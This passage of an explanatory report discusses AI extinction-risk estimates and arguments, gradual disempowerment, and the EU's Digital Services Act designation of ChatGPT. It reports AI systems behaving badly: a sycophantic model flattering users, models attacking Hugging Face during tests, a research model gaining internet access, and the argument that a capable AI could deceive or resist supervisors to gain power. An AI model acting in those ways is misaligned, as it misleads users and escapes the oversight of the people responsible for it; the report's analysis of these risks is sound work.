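Individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Such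 lists need some care because sources can give different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Many of these people were answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 46% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In the 2023 post that figure comes from, *My views on "doom"*, it was his probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die in those ten years at 20%. Any of these numbers could be listed as his "p(doom)", the field's nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe.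 Dario Amodei's often-quoted 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean human extinction.

Hubinger's estimate of over 10% also covers a much shorter period than the panel's 10%, ten years rather than about 74. If the risk were spread evenly over each period, his estimate would imply a risk of at least 1.05% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)) and theirs about 0.14%, so his annual risk is at least seven times as high. The true gap is wider, because his estimate is for the death of everyone and theirs is for the death of a tenth of humanity.

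Estimates also depend on how capable people assume AI will become. The panel's experts gave 2% for one scenario and 10% for another. Two people who agree on how dangerous a superhuman machine would be can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of five if one of them doubts that anyone will build it soon.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can produce logically inconsistent answers. In the 2022 edition of the researcher survey, the typical answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan points out that it rose to 10% when the question mentioned humans losing control of AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so an outcome caused that way cannot be more likely than one caused in any way. The second question may have made the danger easier to picture.

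The choice of respondents matters at least as much. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used the 2023 researchers' question, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from 40–60% to 60–80% in an hour. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk, and the audience had chosen to come, so the results are not a guide to public opinion, but they do show that an hour of argument can easily move a newcomer's estimate by 20 points.

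Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and their median answer was 10%. Nine-tenths answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the humans'. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models probably learned their answers from similar text, including earlier surveys. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. But millions of people could ask a chatbot this question and conclude that experts agree on 10%.

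### What a probability means without past cases

An insurer can estimate that a house has a 0.3% chance of fire each year by counting past fires. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, so a figure like Hubinger's expresses a *degree of belief*. Someone who says 10% is roughly as confident that the event will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Such a belief can still be reasonable or unreasonable.

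Degrees of belief can still be tested when someone states many of them. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events and about 20 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. A single forecast about human extinction cannot be checked this way. The best substitute would be to trust the forecasters who have been most accurate on other questions, and the 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to identify them.

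By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' lower concern about AI in particular, though underestimating AI's progress in mathematics does not mean they are wrong about whether it will kill people.

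A rough estimate can still be useful. If a government would pay for a precaution at a 1% risk of catastrophe, it doesn't have to decide whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. The problem comes when someone multiplies a rough 10% by eight billion people and treats the result as a measured count, like the number of road deaths.

### The argument for concern

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is one of the most careful versions of the argument. Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had come true.

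| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically at a very high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use but unsafe | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
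| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Because the probabilities are multiplied, reasonable people can reach very different estimates. Someone who halves every number in the table gets 0.08%, which is 64 times lower, without considering any step absurd.

Most of the controversy is about the third and fourth steps. In training, a model may learn to pursue something other than what its developers wanted, as OpenAI found when it rewarded ChatGPT for thumbs-up ratings and the model learned to flatter users. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who responded to Coxon, said the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan.

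A slightly wrong goal would matter little in a weak system. But a system that plans well would have a reason to deceive or resist the people supervising it, whatever its goal, because most goals are easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an essay in which Sam Altman wrote that such a machine probably "doesn't care about us much either way" and might wipe people out while pursuing something else.

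Misuse is a more direct route to catastrophe than an AI takeover, since the AI can do exactly what its user wants. It requires only a capable model, a person who wants to cause a disaster, and defences that fail. The model could help that person design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Misuse seems less likely than a takeover to kill everyone, because a human attacker has limited means and other people would fight back, but it could still kill a great many people.

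### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them. Even if methods improve quickly, hospitals, banks and armies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

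Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the step in the extinction argument where AI gains power. They think nobody would let a system make important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones, so a system with disastrous goals would usually reveal them while it could still do little damage. They also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings control over the world. People use tools too, including AI, and can limit a system in many ways, such as audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email systems that catch scams. They think numerical estimates of extinction risk have no sound basis, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of shock than restrict AI to a few companies.

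Their account fits much of the evidence on AI already in use. Robotaxis have expanded city by city over many years, and regulators have restricted them when they failed. Some members of the 2026 panel similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

The argument that cautious customers slow the adoption of AI applies less well inside the companies that develop it. They can use a new model in their own software work as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers such as hospitals. The models that attacked Hugging Face and other targets did so during tests, before any customer had decided to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that people noticed, investigated and tightened security, as they do with normal technology. How reassuring this is depends on whether the first serious failure of a much more capable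 system would also be small enough to learn from.

Competition weakens their argument too. If Coxon and Marks describe their colleagues accurately, people who think a technology might kill everyone are building it anyway because they fear that someone worse will build it first. Companies under such pressure may give a system important work before it has proved reliable. A good record on minor tasks is also limited evidence about major ones, since a system may behave differently when the stakes or opportunities change. Methods for forecasting rare behaviour could help, but someone must first specify the behaviour to forecast.

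### Danger without public users

The hypothetical chatbot caused more injuries as more people used it, but the danger of a takeover by a research model would not depend on public use in this way. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains such models without any live internet connection. The public was not using that model, so whatever danger it posed did not depend on how many people used ChatGPT.

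Hubinger's fear is of this kind. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he considers the risk from current models low and worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. Citing his 10% figure as a reason to fear today's chatbots therefore misreads him. The danger he describes would threaten everyone, including people who don't use AI.

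Popular products have an indirect effect because their revenue helps pay for more capable models. Someone who fears superintelligence therefore has a reason to care how much money the industry makes, but that concern is different from thinking the products are dangerous to use.

### Catastrophes that come through wide use

The risk of misuse depends more directly on the number of users. Suppose one person in 100 million wants to build a weapon that could kill millions, and a model gives each such person a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a year. With a million users, the chance of a disaster is about one in 100,000 a year. With a billion users, ten of them want the weapon, and the chance is about 1% a year. The model is no more capable, but the risk to everyone, including people who never use AI, is a thousand times higher. These numbers are invented and ignore the chance that someone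 would succeed without the model, but the reasoning explains why a company might release a dangerous model only to customers it has checked, as Anthropic did at first with its Mythos model in 2026.

Shared faults could also cause a disaster without any malice. Forecasters who expected an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage most often named cyberattacks and mistakes that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the likely causes. Electricity companies or hospitals that relied on the same model could fail at the same time. The experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that an event of this size, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Their definition includes financial losses in which nobody dies, but such an event is much more likely than extinction and would result mainly from widespread deployment.

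### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger that arises entirely from wide use. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose a practical reason to look after the people they no longer depend on.

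Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose the ability to influence their own future, and perhaps to secure what they need to live, without any AI system rebelling. The process could begin with companies replacing some staff with AI to keep up with competitors. Wages would then make up a smaller part of the economy, so the government would rely less on taxing them and more on taxing AI companies, which would gain influence over the laws. Citizens would get their news and advice from AI systems and find it harder to organise against the change. Each decision may be sensible for whoever makes it, but it makes the next one harder to resist.

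Countries that live on oil revenue give the idea some support, since governments that don't depend on taxes often listen less to their citizens. But Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Even if their labour lost its value, people could also keep their influence through ownership and the vote, and they could use AI to monitor their governments. The main disagreement is over whether those powers would last long without economic bargaining power, and there is no close precedent to settle it.

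Present evidence shows at most the first step of this process. Young people's job prospects have worsened in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has kept growing, and institutions still depend heavily on human work. Like other accumulative risks, the process would be hard to notice within a single job or conversation, and a user who gave up AI while others kept using it would mostly fall behind.

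Three catastrophic risks concern widely deployed AI: gradual disempowerment, misuse by a few among very many users, and the failure of systems that many institutions share. These risks give governments reason to limit access to the most dangerous abilities, avoid running essential services on a single model, and watch whether people are losing their bargaining power. The sudden takeover that most people picture when a pollster mentions human survival depends mainly on what a handful of companies build and test before release.

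## The European Union's user threshold and ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the law under which it is investigating X over Grok, uses the number of users to decide which online platforms and search engines to supervise more closely. Those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have stricter duties once the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them. Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with that designation.

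### Why the threshold is 45 million

According to the preamble in the Council of the European Union's text of the act, very large services should have heavier duties because they may cause risks to society "different in scope and impact from those caused by smaller platforms". If the EU's population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to a tenth of the new population.

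The European Commission reviewed the rule in *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) and kept it. The Commission pointed out that a failure by a very large service can harm people in several countries and be hard to identify and correct.

Cost is another reason to spare smaller companies. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform up to €260 million a year. Spread over 159 million users, that would be about €1.60 each. A service with a million users would probably spend less in total, but even a tenth of the €260 million would be €26 per user.

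The number of users decides only which companies have these duties. A company assessing its risks must consider how severe and how probable they are. The preamble suggests looking at how many people a problem could affect, whether the damage is irreversible and how hard it would be to put right. But the article on risk assessment does not require comparison with a baseline, so a company could report a large total without showing any excess harm.

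### How ChatGPT passed the threshold

The act requires search engines and platforms to publish their EU user numbers every six months. OpenAI reports user numbers only for ChatGPT's search function, which looks up information on the web.

| Period | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| To October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
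| Figure used for the designation in August 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the last from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. All are OpenAI's own counts. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that the Commission publishes such numbers without endorsing the method used to produce them. The method matters little for ChatGPT, which has four times as many users as the threshold requires. It matters more for the gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day with 46.6 million users, because an overcount of 4% could mean that Roblox was actually below the threshold.

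A six-month average also understates the current size of a fast-growing service. If a service has 10 million users in its first month and gains 10 million more each month, it has 60 million in the sixth month but a six-month average of 35 million.

The Commission then took 11 months to act on ChatGPT's figures for September 2025. It had hoped to decide by the end of March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). By contrast, it designated the online marketplace Shein two months after Shein reported its user numbers. Lawyers disagreed about how to classify ChatGPT, whereas nobody doubted that a marketplace was a platform.

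### What OpenAI has to do, and when

Reports differ slightly on the deadline. PPC Land gives the end of December 2026, while the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives "by January 2027". The act's extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, which would be 31 December if OpenAI received its notice on 31 August.

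As of early December 2026, none of the duties in this table is in force yet, so ChatGPT has to follow only the general rules for search engines, which already applied to it.

| Duty | What OpenAI will have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, children and well-being, every year and before launching features likely to affect these risks critically |
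| Mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds |
| Audit | Have independent auditors check its compliance every year |
| Data access | Give approved researchers data for studying these risks |
| Advertising | Keep a public archive of the adverts it shows |

The first risk assessment is due by the day the duties begin. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

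Data access could be the most useful of these duties. OpenAI has said that its safeguards cut bad responses to suicidal users by 65%, but it did not say how common those responses had been. Approved researchers could request that kind of figure, and auditors could check the company's method. But the right to request data has been hard to use so far. Germany's regulator received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land.

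Enforcement is also slow. The Commission designated Temu, another online marketplace, in May 2024, opened a case against it that October, and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and took equally long, it would decide around August 2028. Verfassungsblog adds that the Commission is a political body under pressure from the United States, which could affect how firmly it enforces the law.

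### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT clearly fits this definition when it searches the web. It answers in a paragraph instead of a list of links, but the definition allows any format. They also cite the preamble of the EU's AI Act, which mentions chatbots that search the web as a possible kind of search engine.

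Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is weaker for answers that ChatGPT gives from memory. They reason that training condenses much of the internet into the model, which then serves the same purpose as a search engine's index. But a model answering from memory does not search any websites, and the act counts people as users of a search engine only if they see "indexed" information. Their reading would also make almost any general chatbot a search engine, even one with no connection to the web.

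Another difficulty is that the DSA mainly covers intermediaries, companies that pass on or store other people's material. Lorente and Gardhouse cite Hacker and colleagues (2023), who objected that a chatbot writes its own text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT also stores users' prompts and "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot that paying customers can build and share publicly. They would therefore treat ChatGPT as a search engine with some features of a platform.

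Calling ChatGPT a platform could have helped OpenAI, because platforms generally have *safe harbour*, meaning they are not liable for what their users upload. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content. German courts, by contrast, have treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own speech.

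The Commission's press release briefly explains that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine because it is a "hybrid service" that responds to users in ways that include searching the web. The legal scholar Tobias Mast considers this reasonable, but in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) he warns that some of the act's rules fit chatbots badly. On 3 September he also noted that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself.

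### Conversations the designation may not cover

It is unclear how far the designation applies when ChatGPT does not search the web. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election, where the stricter rules should cover a request for the candidates' names but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Such a conversation is closer to the experiments in which chatbots changed people's political opinions.

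The same uncertainty affects users in distress. A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, or asks whether their relatives are following them, may get a reply that involves no search. The act requires a company to assess the risk of serious harm to mental well-being, but OpenAI could argue that it must assess only the harm its search function causes. The strongest evidence against ChatGPT would then concern the part of the product that the rules are least certain to cover.

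A narrow reading has precedents. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messaging. It designated WhatsApp for Channels, a feature for public broadcasts.

But Vermeulen and Lemoine also see a way to include ordinary conversations. A company must assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and the chat function could count as a related system. This reading is sensible because the same model writes both kinds of answer and automatically determines when to search. A user may not notice the difference. The Commission says it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function counts.

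Even full coverage would not guarantee a check before every risky change. OpenAI must assess new features that are likely to have a critical impact, but its April 2025 update made the chatbot more flattering without adding a feature. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects AI companies to find these assessments harder than older online services do, because AI products change quickly and there is little guidance.

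### Computing power, business users and revenue

Other laws on AI rely less on audience size. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below that level as posing a systemic risk. One criterion is reach, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

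California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally.

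| What the law measures | Threshold | When a regulator can know |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (DSA) | 45 million in the EU | After the service has grown |
| Computing power (AI Act) | More than 10²⁵ operations | Before training ends |
| Business users (AI Act) | 10,000 registered in the EU | After businesses have signed up |
| Computing power and revenue (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year | After a year of large sales |

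A user count is a good measure of exposure, so a regulator with limited staff should start with the most widely used services. The number is also fairly easy to check, because a company already counts its users to sell subscriptions and adverts.

But a user count doesn't measure how harmful a service is. Suppose one service has 50 million users and seriously harms one in 10 million of them a year, while another has a million users and harms one in 1,000. Only the first passes the threshold, although it harms five people a year and the second harms 1,000. A user count also leaves out people who are affected without being users, such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects.

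A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even with a few thousand users, and the research model that gained access to the internet in September 2026 had no public users. Computing power is a better trigger for regulating dangers like these than the number of users because a regulator can apply it before release, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a threshold will miss more of them unless lawmakers lower it.

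Computing power is also a poor guide to everyday harm, since a small update can make a chatbot more flattering. The AI Act's business-user criterion covers a different danger, that a flaw in one model can reach customers who have never heard of its developer if thousands of companies build products on it. Revenue mainly shows which companies can afford to comply. A well-funded start-up could train a very powerful model and avoid California's strictest duties because its revenue was still low.

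The biggest practical weakness of a user threshold is that it takes effect only after a service has grown. When OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, the service had 500 million weekly users worldwide, but its latest figure for EU users of its search feature was still below 45 million. However quickly the Commission worked, it could not have designated ChatGPT on that figure. The act lets regulators demand more frequent user numbers from fast-growing services, which would shorten the delay but not remove it.

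The EU can partly make up for these weaknesses by applying both of its laws to the same company. Burges Salmon warns that the two sets of duties are not well aligned, so OpenAI may have to assess similar risks twice under different rules. The Commission must evaluate the DSA by 17 November 2027 and has said it may then reconsider whether the act's categories suit generative AI. By then OpenAI should have completed at least one risk assessment of ChatGPT, which will show whether the company included ordinary conversations.
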